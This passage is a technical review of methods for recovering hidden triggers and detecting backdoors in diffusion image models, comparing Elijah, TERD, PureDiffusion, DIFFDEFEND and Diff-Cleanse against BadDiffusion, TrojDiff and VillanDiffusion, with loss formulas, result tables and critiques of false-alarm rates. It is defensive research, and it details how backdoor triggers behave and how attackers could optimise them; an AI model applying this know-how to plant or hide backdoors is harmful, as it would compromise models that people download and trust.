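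Mo and colleagues criticise the choice for this reason. They list the coefficient as inaccessible to the defender because the attacker decides how the trigger enters the training loss. They describe 0.5 as a compromise between TrojDiff, where the coefficient is 0, and BadDiffusion, where they say it approaches 1. But the formula they list for BadDiffusion would approach 1 only if α_T fell to 0, and α_T is 0.98. The value 0.5 is therefore almost exactly BadDiffusion's coefficient rather than a midpoint between the two attacks, so the method depends more on that attack than their description suggests.

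In the general form given in *VillanDiffusion* by Chou and colleagues, the coefficient also depends on how the attacker makes the trigger fade and which sampler the attacker is targeting. A defender can read the noise schedule from the downloaded model but has to guess these two choices.

A defender can get around this by running the search with several coefficients and testing each recovered pattern, which is practical because each search is short. This would cover both TrojDiff, which uses 0, and BadDiffusion, which uses 0.5. But each extra search raises the chance of wrongly flagging a clean model, and coefficients near 1 are almost useless because a clean model fits any pattern at those values.

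### Recovered triggers that work without matching

Elijah usually recovers a pattern that differs from the attacker's trigger but still makes the backdoored model generate the target. An and colleagues show the two patterns side by side, note the difference, and conclude that the attack doesn't tie the backdoor to one precise pattern.

Truong and Le measured how inexact these patterns are. They ran Elijah on 32 × 32 DDPM models with triggers they had chosen to be difficult, then computed the recovered triggers' ASR and their distance from the true triggers.

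| True trigger | Target | Distance from true trigger | ASR of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning sign | Cat | 30.32 | 95.45% |
| House | Hat | 31.98 | 92.47% |
| First warning sign | Hat | 31.11 | 78.43% |
| Tree | Hat | 35.21 | 50.72% |
| Small stop sign | Hat | 38.72 | 28.42% |
| Second warning sign | Cat | 36.44 | 12.04% |
| Large stop sign | Hat | 40.37 | 0% |

A distance of 30 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.55 per value, on a scale from −1 to 1. By comparison, a blank guess would be only about 24 away from a 14 × 14 white square. So the recovered patterns are all poor copies, yet some work almost every time. The closest ones tend to work best, but distance alone predicts success only weakly.

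BadDiffusion's training probably explains this. Chou and colleagues paste the trigger onto a variety of clean images, so the network learns to return about half of the entire picture, including the background, and to move towards the target whatever the background is. A candidate that combines the trigger with some image-like background can therefore activate the backdoor. It can also satisfy Elijah's loss about as well as the bare trigger does, so the search doesn't favour the bare trigger.

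Mo and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Averaged over six settings per attack, the distance between the trigger Elijah recovered and the true trigger was 32.90 for BadDiffusion and 43.03 for VillanDiffusion, both of which paste their triggers onto clean images. The distance was 22.60 for TrojDiff, which does not. However, TrojDiff's blending also makes its triggers fainter, which alone would reduce the distance.

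The poison rate also affects how well Elijah recovers a working trigger. In Truong and Le's tests with the small stop sign and the hat, it did particularly poorly at a rate of about 10% and improved as the rate rose. An and colleagues report detecting BadDiffusion models at every rate they tried, from 5% to 90%. The two results aren't directly comparable, since Elijah can flag a model even if the recovered trigger rarely produces the exact target.

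An inexact trigger is good enough for detection tests based on the images it produces. It is less reliable for tests based on the pattern itself, or for screening incoming noise by comparing it with the recovered trigger. A failed search is also weak evidence that a model is clean. The large stop sign worked as a trigger for the attacker, but the pattern Elijah recovered never produced the hat.

A backdoor can respond to patterns other than the attacker's trigger, which both helps and hinders removal. An and colleagues found that training a model to ignore the recovered pattern also disabled the attacker's real trigger, even though the two differed. But in one experiment, after 20 updates had made the real trigger harmless, they ran the same search again and found another pattern that still produced the target. A repaired model therefore needs a new search, because a defender who tests it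 only with the original trigger, or only with the first recovered one, could declare it safe too early.

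## Recovering the trigger from several steps or from the outputs

Elijah's one-step search uses a fixed shift coefficient of 0.5, which suits BadDiffusion better than the other attacks. Four later methods don't use this fixed value. TERD cancels the coefficient, PureDiffusion works it out for each timestep, and DIFFDEFEND fits it together with the trigger. Diff-Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the generated images similar to each other, without using the shift. None of the four searches uses real images, though some have other requirements.

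### Cancelling the coefficient with two noise inputs

Mo and colleagues built TERD around a comparison of two noise inputs. Suppose a BadDiffusion network receives a noise sample ε₁ plus its trigger r at timestep T. It predicts roughly ε₁ + λ_T · r. The defender knows ε₁ and can subtract it, which leaves λ_T · r. Another noise sample, ε₂, leaves the same remainder, so the difference between the two remainders is about 0 whatever the coefficient is. The same is true of TrojDiff, whose coefficient is 0. The search therefore adjusts a candidate pattern τ to reduce

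L(τ) = ‖[ε_θ(x_t(ε₁, τ), t) − ε₁] − [ε_θ(x_t(ε₂, τ), t) − ε₂]‖ − μ · ‖τ‖

Here x_t(ε, τ) is a noisy image that contains the noise ε and the pattern τ. The last term keeps the search away from the blank pattern. Its weight μ is 0.00005 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0005 on larger images.

The subtraction removes the coefficient, but the defender still needs the target to build the noisy image. TERD first replaces the target with random Gaussian values and uses only timesteps 990 to 1,000, where the image's weight is at most 0.007. Mo and colleagues prove that the noised target and its noised substitute get no easier to tell apart as the timestep increases, so the substitution matters least at the highest timesteps.

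In a refinement stage after 3,000 updates, the defender feeds the candidate trigger into a ten-step DDIM sampler and uses the resulting picture as a better estimate of the target. For another 1,000 updates, the loss is the average of two paired comparisons, one near timestep T and one in the last ten timesteps, where the noisy image is almost the finished picture. The defender computes gradients through all ten sampler steps.

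The published formula for the last ten timesteps gives the network the same finished picture both times, so the two predictions cancel and the comparison no longer depends on the network. The pseudocode avoids this problem by giving the two inputs different noise.

Mo and colleagues derive the paired loss from the attacks' training loss. If a network has learned its backdoor perfectly, the paired difference must be 0 at the true trigger. But a difference near 0 does not prove that a network has a backdoor. At timestep T, an ideal clean network returns the noise plus the whole of any added pattern, so the paired difference is almost 0 for every τ. The size term would then make τ grow without limit.

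Mo and colleagues report the opposite, that searches on clean models end close to the blank pattern. This is probably because real networks estimate noise less accurately when the input is far from their training data. A large unfamiliar pattern then raises the paired error, while a backdoored network stays accurate around its own trigger because it trained on such inputs. If so, the estimation stage works by finding patterns that were in the training data, and the shift itself matters less.

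On CIFAR-10, the triggers TERD recovered were closer to the true ones than Elijah's for all three attacks. The average distance was 20.69 compared with Elijah's 32.90 for BadDiffusion, 4.26 compared with 22.60 for TrojDiff, and 30.03 compared with 43.03 for VillanDiffusion. Averaged over the attacks, TERD's distance was 18.33 with both of its stages, 21.90 with the estimation loss alone and 23.56 with the refinement loss alone.

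TERD uses the same formula for every attack, but with different settings. For TrojDiff, Mo and colleagues also optimise γ, the number that scales down the noise in triggered inputs, while for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion they fix it at 1. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used would have to try both settings.

### Following the shift over many steps

Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, kept the idea of a coefficient and extended it beyond timestep T. Their multi-timestep distribution-shift loss is

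L_MDS(τ) = E[‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − λ_t · τ‖²]

To obtain x_t, the defender adds τ to fresh noise and runs the sampler from timestep T down to t. The model adds the target during these steps, so the defender doesn't have to guess it. Each update uses a randomly chosen t and computes the gradient through every step from T to t. This takes a lot of memory, so the 2024 version uses only the first 10 denoising steps and the 2025 extension only the first 50.

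The extension gives a coefficient formula for each of the three attacks, but only the BadDiffusion formula always matches the attack's training loss.

A defender who cannot read the noise schedule can estimate the coefficients by planting a second backdoor. They choose a surrogate trigger s, train it into a copy of the suspect model, run the copy on triggered noise and calculate

λ_t = (ε_θ(x_t, t) · s) / ‖s‖²

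where the dot multiplies matching values and adds up the results. This measures how much of s the prediction contains. The noise does little damage to the estimate. With a 14 × 14 white square as s, random variation in one prediction changes the result by only about 0.04.

Truong and Le justify the substitution by observing that the coefficients do not depend on the trigger or target. However, the coefficients vary by attack, so a defender who plants a BadDiffusion backdoor obtains BadDiffusion's coefficients even if the hidden backdoor came from TrojDiff. Planting a backdoor also requires training images, although synthetic ones might be good enough.

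The separate coefficients make almost no difference in the range of timesteps that PureDiffusion uses. On the standard 1,000-step schedule, the BadDiffusion coefficient is 0.5025 at timestep 1,000 and 0.5024 at timestep 950, so Elijah's constant of 0.5 would be nearly as accurate across that range. PureDiffusion's advantage over Elijah on BadDiffusion models must therefore come from something other than better coefficients.

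Using more steps is not automatically better, because in an ideal network, later steps do not separate right from wrong patterns more clearly either. If the network treats a pattern as ordinary noise, about 1% of it disappears at each step. The network's prediction contains 1.00 of the pattern at timestep 1,000 and about 0.61 at timestep 950. The gap from the expected 0.50 therefore shrinks from 0.50 to 0.11, and would reach 0 about 70 steps into the run.

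A more plausible explanation is that the candidate trigger has to keep a real network on the backdoored path for many consecutive predictions. A pattern that fits the first prediction by accident may fail a few steps later. This would also explain why the multi-timestep loss improves the recovered trigger's ASR more than its resemblance to the original.

In the 2024 results, with the tree as the trigger and the hat as the target, PureDiffusion's trigger had an ASR of 87.5%, compared with 56.25% for Elijah's, but it was still 30.60 away from the true trigger. According to the paper's text, PureDiffusion had the smaller distance in every test, but the results contain one exception. For the first warning sign paired with the cat, its distance was 31.71, compared with 29.88 for Elijah.

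Every ASR in these tests is a multiple of 6.25%, which suggests only 16 images per trigger. For the first warning sign and the hat, Elijah's ASR rose from 18.75% in the 2024 version of the work to 78.43% in the 2025 version. Sixteen images are too few for a precise estimate, but sampling error cannot explain a gap that large. The models or the random starting points probably differed, so a single search is weak evidence of how well a method handles a particular trigger.

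### Comparing two runs towards the same target

The 2025 extension adds a denoising-consistency loss. The defender starts two runs with different noise, ε₁ and ε₂, and the same candidate trigger. At a chosen timestep, they subtract the known noise part, n(ε), from each prediction and measure what remains:

L_DC(τ) = E[‖(ε_θ(x_t, t) − n(ε₁)) − (ε_θ(x_t′, t) − n(ε₂))‖²]

If both runs lead to the same target, the remainders should match. At timestep T, this is essentially TERD's paired comparison without the size term. At later timesteps, TERD computes its noisy images from a formula, while PureDiffusion uses those the suspect model produces.

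The target is still very faint in the first 50 steps, with a weight of only about 0.01 in the noisy image at timestep 950. An ideal clean network would therefore pass this test almost as easily as a backdoored one. Like TERD's loss, this one probably depends on real networks predicting noise less accurately for unfamiliar patterns.

Truong and Le tested the losses separately and together.

| Loss | Distance from true trigger | ASR of recovered trigger |
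|---|---|---|
| Multi-timestep shift only | 29.82 | 92.75% |
| Denoising consistency only | 19.33 | 72.89% |
| Multi-timestep shift, then consistency | 18.26 | 93.12% |

The order of the losses matters because the shift loss finds a pattern that activates the backdoor, and the consistency loss then brings that pattern closer to the attacker's trigger. The full method uses 30 updates with the shift loss and 500 with the consistency loss. The consistency loss needs no coefficient, so it may correct errors left by a wrong formula in the shift stage. For TrojDiff's default triggers, PureDiffusion's distance was 6.02, close to TERD's 4.88, even though PureDiffusion's coefficient for TrojDiff does not match that attack's training.

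Truong and Le also ran TERD, with its published settings, on the DDPM models whose triggers they had chosen to be difficult.

| Trigger | Target | TERD: distance | TERD: ASR | PureDiffusion: distance | PureDiffusion: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | Hat | 12.84 | 96.44% | 12.72 | 98.78% |
| First warning sign | Cat | 13.01 | 97.21% | 12.80 | 99.23% |
| House | Cat | 13.89 | 93.67% | 12.43 | 99.92% |
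| First warning sign | Hat | 39.23 | 0% | 14.32 | 89.23% |
| Large stop sign | Hat | 39.89 | 0% | 26.26 | 69.35% |
| Small stop sign | Hat | 40.32 | 0% | 15.63 | 91.32% |
| Second warning sign | Cat | 41.21 | 0% | 22.56 | 78.89% |
| Tree | Hat | 41.23 | 0% | 23.26 | 88.76% |

TERD either found a good copy of the trigger or missed it completely. It recovered the first warning sign when the target was the cat but missed it when the target was the hat, so the trigger's shape cannot be the only cause of the failures. A search that settles on the wrong pattern would produce results like these, and restarting it from different random patterns might succeed in some of the failed cases. On score-based models, TERD's results were more mixed, with ASRs from 0% to 96.75%, while PureDiffusion's ranged from 56.23% to 99.65%.

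In nearly half of the cases Truong and Le tried, the trigger PureDiffusion recovered activated the backdoor more often than the attacker's own. In the 2024 tests, the attacker's first warning-sign trigger produced the cat 62.5% of the time, while the recovered trigger produced it every time. This may again be because BadDiffusion trains on triggers pasted onto images.

Attackers can exploit this too. When Truong and Le started the search from the true trigger, the optimised trigger reached 100% ASR on a model with 20 epochs of backdoor training, while the original reached only about 90% after 100 epochs. A high ASR is therefore good evidence that a recovered pattern works, but it does not show that the pattern is the attacker's.

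### Fitting the coefficients together with the trigger

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling*, treat the coefficients as further unknowns. Their method, DIFFDEFEND, adjusts τ and one coefficient for each of three timesteps, 1,000, 500 and 250, to reduce

L(τ, λ) = Σ_t ‖E[ε_θ(ε + λ_t · τ, t)] − λ_prev · τ‖²

The subscript "prev" refers to the timestep listed before t, so the prediction at 500 should contain the coefficient from 1,000, and the prediction at 250 should contain the coefficient from 500. Nothing comes before 1,000, so the pseudocode wraps around and pairs it with 250.

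The search starts with random Gaussian values for τ and 1.0 for every coefficient. It makes 500 updates, each averaging 32 predictions per timestep. The learning rate is 0.1 for the trigger and 0.01 for the coefficients. For a 50-step DDIM sampler, Yang and colleagues use steps 50, 25 and 12 instead.

Yang and colleagues take the condition from Elijah's full inversion loss but change it in two ways. DIFFDEFEND links timesteps hundreds of steps apart instead of adjacent ones, and it feeds the network pure noise plus the pattern at every timestep. At timestep 250, an ordinary input is an image weighted by 0.72 plus noise weighted by 0.69, so the network has never trained on anything like pure noise plus the pattern at that timestep.

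Yang and colleagues measured the benefit of using several timesteps by comparing the recovered triggers with the true ones. The mean squared error was 0.156 with one timestep, 0.043 with two and 0.018 with three. For the white 8 × 8 square they used as a trigger for BadDiffusion, a blank guess on a 32 × 32 image would have an error of 0.0625. By that standard, the one-step result is worse than a blank guess and the three-step result is better. An error of 0.018 corresponds to a distance of about 7.4 on a 32 × 32 colour image. PureDiffusion's distance for BadDiffusion's default triggers was 16.80, but those triggers included larger shapes.

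The extra timesteps may help less than the comparison suggests. Yang and colleagues say the one-step method fixes the coefficient at 1, but Elijah uses 0.5. If the one-step tests used 1, which steers the search away from BadDiffusion's trigger, some of the improvement comes from replacing a bad coefficient. A fairer baseline would have used 0.5, or fitted the coefficient at timestep T alone.

Their estimate of the sampling error also looks too low. They report that the average of 32 predictions varied by less than 1% of the shift. For a working noise predictor at timestep T, that average should vary by about 0.18 at each value, compared with a BadDiffusion shift of 0.5 where the trigger is 1. Repeated updates can average out much of this variation, but the average from one batch cannot be that precise.

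### Why a loss of zero does not prove a backdoor

According to Theorem 1 of Yang and colleagues, DIFFDEFEND's loss reaches 0 if and only if the model is backdoored and τ is the true trigger. If the theorem were correct, a defender could diagnose a model from the loss alone. The calculations below, which are not in their paper, test the theorem using the ideal clean response and BadDiffusion's training loss.

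The proof uses the wrong average for a clean network's predictions on noise with a pattern added. At timestep T, an ideal clean network returns almost all of any added pattern, so its average prediction is about λ_1000 · τ. The proof instead uses 0, which is approximately correct for ordinary noise. The left side of each condition would then be 0 and the right side would not, so a clean model could never satisfy it.

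At timestep 1,000, the loss requires the average prediction to be λ_250 · τ. When λ_1000 and λ_250 are equal, a clean model meets this condition almost exactly for any pattern. Both values start at 1.0 in every search, so at that point the condition doesn't distinguish a random pattern in a clean model from a trigger in a backdoored one.

The other two timesteps may or may not reveal that the model is clean. If the clean network treats the whole pattern as noise, its prediction contains 1.04 times the added pattern at timestep 500 and 1.45 times at timestep 250. Going once round the loop then multiplies the coefficient by about 1.5, but the conditions require it to return to its starting value. If the network treats part of the pattern as image content, the multiplier is lower. For some patterns it could be close to 1, and a clean model would then nearly satisfy all three conditions.

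A simpler counterexample holds even under the theorem's own assumption. If all three coefficients are 0, the network receives only noise, its predictions average to 0, and the expected shift is also 0, so the loss is 0 for every model and every τ. Yang and colleagues require τ to have a size above 0, which excludes the blank pattern but not zero coefficients. The loss depends only on the products λ_t · τ, so doubling τ and halving every coefficient leaves it unchanged. The loss therefore cannot determine the size of the trigger either, and the size has to depend on the starting values and learning rates.

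The theorem also fails in the other direction, because a true trigger need not bring the loss to 0. The table uses the weights from BadDiffusion's own training process.

| Timestep | Trigger weight in the input | Trigger shift in the prediction | Shift that DIFFDEFEND's pairing requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| 250 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.72 |

If the network responds in proportion to the trigger, as Yang and colleagues assume, changing the coefficients does not fix the mismatch. Going around the loop once would multiply the coefficient by about 0.42, so only coefficients of 0 would satisfy all three conditions. A real BadDiffusion network may respond differently, because its training inputs at timesteps 500 and 250 also contain the target, which DIFFDEFEND's inputs lack.

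The measured results still stand, because Yang and colleagues compared recovered triggers with triggers they already knew, and the error of 0.018 does not depend on the theorem. Their detector also examines generated images rather than the loss, so a clean model with a low loss could still be classified as clean. The experiments are evidence that the whole procedure works on the attacks tested, but they do not show that a low loss identifies a backdoor or that consistency between timesteps explains the improvement. Final losses and coefficients from searches on clean models would test these claims more directly.

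### Searching for a pattern that makes the images alike

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) searches for the trigger using the finished images. It adjusts a candidate pattern until the images generated from different noise are as similar as possible, without assuming anything about how the pattern shifts the model's predictions at intermediate steps.

The defender adds the candidate trigger to a batch of noise, generates images from it and passes them through a pretrained image encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector so that similar images have similar vectors. The similarity loss is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between these vectors, so it is 0 when they all point in the same direction. To update the candidate, Jiang and colleagues use the general forward formula that the attacks share to relate the generated image to the starting noise.

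Jiang and colleagues found that clean models also have patterns that make their outputs alike, which they call natural triggers, so similarity alone is not enough to identify a backdoor trigger. The images these natural triggers produce are usually meaningless, such as a plain colour or random noise. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an entropy loss, which penalises images with an entropy below 0.1 or above 8.5. Entropy measures how varied the pixel values in an image are.

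Without the entropy loss, the average ASR of the recovered triggers fell from 92% to 61% for BadDiffusion, from 91% to 44% for VillanDiffusion and from 84% to 61% for TrojDiff. In the failed searches, the models generated near-identical plain or noisy images. Tightening the entropy limits to 1.0 and 7.5 gave similar results. The loss relies on the attacker's target being a recognisable picture. A completely black target image would fall outside the limits, and the search would move away from the real trigger.

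Diff-Cleanse did much better than Elijah on VillanDiffusion models.

| Attack and model | ASR of Elijah's trigger | ASR of Diff-Cleanse's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 56% | 90% |
| BadDiffusion, 256 × 256 faces | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, samplers that add no noise, CIFAR-10 | 9% | 83% |
| VillanDiffusion, samplers that add no noise, 256 × 256 faces | 0% | 95% |
| VillanDiffusion, score-based model | 12% | 88% |
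| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion | 0% | 100% |

The results for samplers that add no noise agree with the first-step calculation, in which these models gave little signal for Elijah's loss. Diff-Cleanse instead uses the finished images, where the backdoor is still obvious.

Using an encoder also lets the search handle targets that are whole classes of images, such as horses. Two horses can differ in almost every pixel and still have similar encodings, so comparing raw pixels would be much less useful here. When TrojDiff targeted a class, the recovered triggers had an ASR of 71% for classes in the training data and 73% for classes outside it.

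### Computing cost and prior knowledge

The reported running times are hard to compare because they come from different graphics cards. The number of noise predictions is a better guide, although most of these searches also compute gradients, which adds computation to each prediction. The estimates below are based on the published settings for a 1,000-step model. Elijah needs 10,000 predictions on 32 × 32 images.

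| Method | Noise schedule | Knowledge of the attack | Predictions per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TERD | Needed to build noisy images | Whether the attack also scales down the noise | At least 20,000 |
| PureDiffusion | Needed for the coefficient formulas | Which attack to use for the formula or simulation | About 206,000 |
| DIFFDEFEND | Not needed for the loss | That the shift is linear in the trigger | 48,000 |
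| Diff-Cleanse | Needed by the sampler | That triggered images are similar and recognisable | A full batch of images for every update |

Mo and colleagues report 11 to 24 minutes for TERD on an A100, less than 1% of the models' training time. Yang and colleagues report about 15 minutes for DIFFDEFEND on an A6000. Truong and Le report about 40 seconds for PureDiffusion on an RTX 4090. That probably covers only the shift stage, because its roughly 6,000 predictions fit that time and the consistency stage needs another 200,000.

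Diff-Cleanse depends most on the speed of the sampler. With the full DDPM sampler, one image takes 1,000 predictions, so a single update with ten images takes 10,000, the same number as Elijah's whole search. A fast sampler needs considerably fewer. The defender doesn't need a coefficient or an estimate of the target, but does need an image encoder that suits the model's subject matter and that someone else has already trained on real images.

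All four methods, as published, require access to the model's weights. Jiang and colleagues call their search "black box" because it does not model the backdoor's inner workings, but they assume white-box access. Truong and Le describe the surrogate-trigger version of PureDiffusion as suitable for a grey-box defender. Such a defender might estimate the coefficients if the provider offered a fine-tuning service. But without the weights, the defender could not compute the gradients that the trigger search uses, so noise logs alone would not be enough.

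## Deciding whether a model is backdoored

A search for a trigger always returns some pattern, even from a clean model, so the defender must decide whether the pattern is evidence of a backdoor. Elijah and Diff-Cleanse add the pattern to fresh noise and check whether the generated images are suspiciously alike. TERD examines the pattern itself, and PureDiffusion does both. None of these tests uses real images, but most need other models to establish a normal range of scores.

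### Tests on the generated images

An and colleagues generate 16 images from different noise samples, each with the recovered trigger added. They then calculate the uniformity score,

S = E[ ‖x_i − x_j‖ ], for i ≠ j

which is the average distance between two of the images. In a backdoored model, a good recovered trigger turns every image into a copy of the target, so the score is close to 0. A clean model has no such target, and its images should vary with the noise.

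They also calculate the total-variation loss, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is low for a smooth picture and high for random speckle. An attacker's target is normally a recognisable picture, whereas a clean model usually produces poor, noisy images when its input contains a pattern it was not trained on. Both scores should therefore be lower for backdoored models.

The natural triggers that Jiang and colleagues found in clean models are an exception, because a batch of plain-coloured images would score low on both measures. Without the entropy limits that steer Diff-Cleanse away from such patterns, its detection accuracy fell from 100% to 65% for BadDiffusion, from 97% to 51% for VillanDiffusion and from 100% to 75% for TrojDiff.

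Diff-Cleanse's own test is the Max Similarity Cluster Ratio, the share of images that belong to the largest group of similar ones. Two images count as similar if the cosine similarity between their encodings is above 0.9, and the test flags the model as backdoored if the ratio reaches 0.5. The published formula divides a number of pairs by a number of images, which can give a result far above 1, so the definition here follows the metric's name instead. The search computes the ratio before each update, up to 100 times, and stops as soon as it reaches 0.5, so a clean model has up to 100 chances to be flagged by mistake.

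Truong and Le calculate the average distance between the suspect model's images twice, with and without the recovered trigger. PureDiffusion flags the model if the distance without the trigger is at least five times the distance with it. The images generated without the trigger serve as the reference, which is useful because how much a model's images normally vary depends on its training data. Portraits, for example, resemble each other more than pictures of frogs and lorries do.

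The tests differ in how well the recovered trigger has to work. The table assumes that the trigger produces the target in some of 16 images, and that the other images are as far from the target as from each other.

| Images showing the target | Average distance, compared with untriggered images | Cluster ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 15 of 16 | 13% | 0.94 |
| 12 of 16 | 45% | 0.75 |
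| 8 of 16 | 77% | 0.50 |
| 4 of 16 | 95% | 0.25 |

Diff-Cleanse would flag the model with 8 matching images, while PureDiffusion's rule would need 15. The average distance between pairs falls slowly as more images match, because each ordinary image is still far from all the others.

Real failures may be less damaging than this. With the large stop sign as the trigger, PureDiffusion's pattern had an ASR of only 69%, but the average distance between the images it produced was 0.00082, about as low as for patterns that worked almost every time. The images that failed the ASR's strict standard for matching the target must still have looked nearly the same as the others.

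### A test on the trigger itself

Mo and colleagues skip the images and measure how far the recovered trigger would move the starting noise from its normal distribution. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a recovered trigger τ and noise scaled by γ, the divergence at a single value of the input is

d_i = ½ · (τ_i² + γ² − 1 − ln γ²)

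If the attack doesn't scale the noise, γ is 1 and d_i is half the square of the trigger's value. TERD then takes the mean and variance of d_i over the whole input, because different triggers affect different statistics. A 14 × 14 white square on a 32 × 32 image gives a mean of 0.096 and a variance of 0.039. A uniform trigger of 0.5 across the whole image gives a higher mean, 0.125, but no variance. Scaling the noise also raises the divergence. With γ at 0.6, as a TrojDiff attacker might choose, the divergence is at least 0.19 everywhere, even where the trigger is blank.

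The test works only if searches on clean models end close to the blank pattern. TERD needs both of its search stages. With the estimation stage alone, the detector wrongly flagged two thirds of clean models, presumably because their searches ended at large patterns. With the refinement loss alone, it flagged no clean models but missed 17% to 22% of the backdoored ones. With both stages, the detector classified every model correctly.

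The recovered trigger doesn't have to resemble the attacker's, or even activate the backdoor, as long as it is large. This is an advantage over the image tests when the search returns a poor copy. But it also means a positive result gives the defender no picture of the target, so the result is harder to check by eye.

PureDiffusion applies both an image test and a divergence test, and flags the model if either is positive. The image test can miss a backdoor with several targets because the images vary, and the divergence test can miss a faint trigger because its divergence can be low. However, the combined rule must produce at least as many false alarms as either test alone. Yet in one experiment, Truong and Le report that the image test correctly passed 93.2% of clean models, the divergence test 98.8%, and the combination 98.9%. This is impossible if all three figures come from the same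 models and thresholds, so the benefit of combining the tests is less certain than the results suggest.

### Results from the methods' own developers

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. One version of the detector is a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on 80% of the clean models and on models backdoored by attacks other than the one under test. For the other version, they used only clean models to set a threshold for each score, targeting a false positive rate of 5%.

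| Attack and model | Random forest | Uniformity threshold | Total-variation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.04% | 98.23% |
| BadDiffusion, faces | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10 | 98.36% | 100% | 96.36% |
| VillanDiffusion, score-based | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, samplers that add no noise | 100% | 100% | 98.50% |

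Testing the random forest on an attack left out of its training data is fairer than testing it on one it was trained on, but the attacks are closely related. BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, for example, both make the diffusion model generate one fixed picture, so the training data already included the kind of behaviour the random forest had to detect.

The other methods have similar reported accuracy. Jiang and colleagues tested Diff-Cleanse on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. They report 97% accuracy for VillanDiffusion on CIFAR-10 with samplers that add no noise, and 100% for every other group. Mo and colleagues report no errors for TERD on 100 clean and 120 backdoored CIFAR-10 models or on two sets of face models. Their thresholds carried over from small images to large ones because the statistics are averages per value.

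DIFFDEFEND uses the same two scores as Elijah and, like Elijah, offers both a trained classifier and a threshold version, but it searches for triggers differently. *A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling* reports an accuracy of nearly 100%. Since the scores are the same, any advantage over Elijah has to come from better triggers. The paper's criticism that Elijah depends on known backdoored models applies only to Elijah's random forest, not to its thresholds.

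### Why thresholds need clean models

A uniformity score means little on its own, because the distance between two images depends on their size and subject, and a clean model's response to a recovered pattern is hard to predict. The defender therefore has to run the same trigger search on clean models, generate 16 images from each, and measure the range of scores.

An and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of the clean models in their reference set score below it. If they pooled all their clean models, the reference set is 80% of 151, or about 120 models, and the threshold is the seventh-lowest score. Because the threshold depends on so few models, the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%, even if future clean models are exactly like the reference set.

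The methods differ in how much reference material they need.

| Test | Reference material |
|---|---|
| Elijah, random forest | Clean models and models backdoored by other attacks |
| Elijah, thresholds | Clean models |
| TERD, trained detector | 5 clean models and 50 backdoored with BadDiffusion |
| TERD, thresholds | 100 clean models |
| PureDiffusion, image test | The suspect model's own untriggered images |
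| PureDiffusion, trigger test | Clean models |
| Diff-Cleanse | No models, but a pretrained image encoder and fixed limits |

Diff-Cleanse uses fixed limits, but Jiang and colleagues chose them from experience with models they had already examined. They also lowered the similarity limit from 0.9 to 0.75 for attacks that target a class of images, which a defender who doesn't know the target could not do with confidence. PureDiffusion's factor of five is a similar judgement. A defender with an unusual model still needs clean examples to find out how often these limits raise false alarms.

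The choice of reference models also matters. Mo and colleagues trained their 100 clean models with BadDiffusion's published code, so differences in training software can't explain differences between the clean and backdoored models. That makes the experiment well controlled but less realistic for a defender who downloads models from many developers. TERD flags a model if either statistic is more than three standard deviations above the clean average. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 0.1% of clean models would exceed each threshold, but 100 models are far too few to check a rate that low. The lack of false alarms in the test is even weaker evidence if the same 100 clean models were used to set the thresholds.

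### False alarms when backdoors are rare

An accuracy close to 100% can overstate how useful a detector would be in practice, because about half or more of the models in the experiments are backdoored. Backdoored models are presumably much rarer on a public repository.

**Example – A repository checks 1,000 models**

A platform runs a detector on 1,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor. The detector catches 92% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It finds about 9 of the 10 backdoors but flags about 50 of the 990 clean models, so about one in six flagged models is backdoored.

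A higher detection rate would make little difference, because there would still be 50 false alarms even if the detector caught all 10 backdoors. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% would cut the false alarms to about 10, but then the threshold would depend on only one or two of the 120 reference models.

TERD's perfect score does not rule out a similar problem. If a detector makes no mistakes on 100 clean models, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean about 30 false alarms in this example. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 clean models with no errors.

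A platform could check 59 flagged models by looking at their images. Sixteen copies of the same pink hat would be convincing evidence of a backdoor, unlike sixteen blurred or speckled images. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that defenders will have little confidence in a detector without visual evidence of the target. But inspection can clear a model only if the search would have found a working trigger had there been one. If the search recovers a poor trigger, a backdoored model could be flagged, look harmless on inspection and be approved by mistake.

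### Conflicting results for Elijah

Later papers tested Elijah again on ordinary visible triggers, and its accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than guessing. Jiang and colleagues measured 100% accuracy on BadDiffusion models, the same as Elijah's developers had reported with the random forest. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026), a paper on a new attack, reports only 32% on VillanDiffusion models with a stop sign as the trigger and a hat as the target. On the same models, TERD scored 91% and PureDiffusion 100%.

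VillanDiffusion is where the results disagree most.

| Tested by | VillanDiffusion models | Elijah's result |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | All types tested | 98.5% to 100% accuracy |
| Jiang and colleagues | Score-based; faces with samplers that add no noise | 100% accuracy |
| Jiang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 with samplers that add no noise | 62% accuracy |
| Jiang and colleagues | Latent diffusion | 50% accuracy |
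| Mo and colleagues | EDM, a continuous diffusion model | 58% of backdoored and 50% of clean models flagged |
| Truong and Le, PureDiffusion paper | Default triggers | 12% of backdoored and 40% of clean models flagged |
| Truong and Le, TooBad paper | Stop sign and hat | 32% accuracy, 15% of backdoored models flagged |

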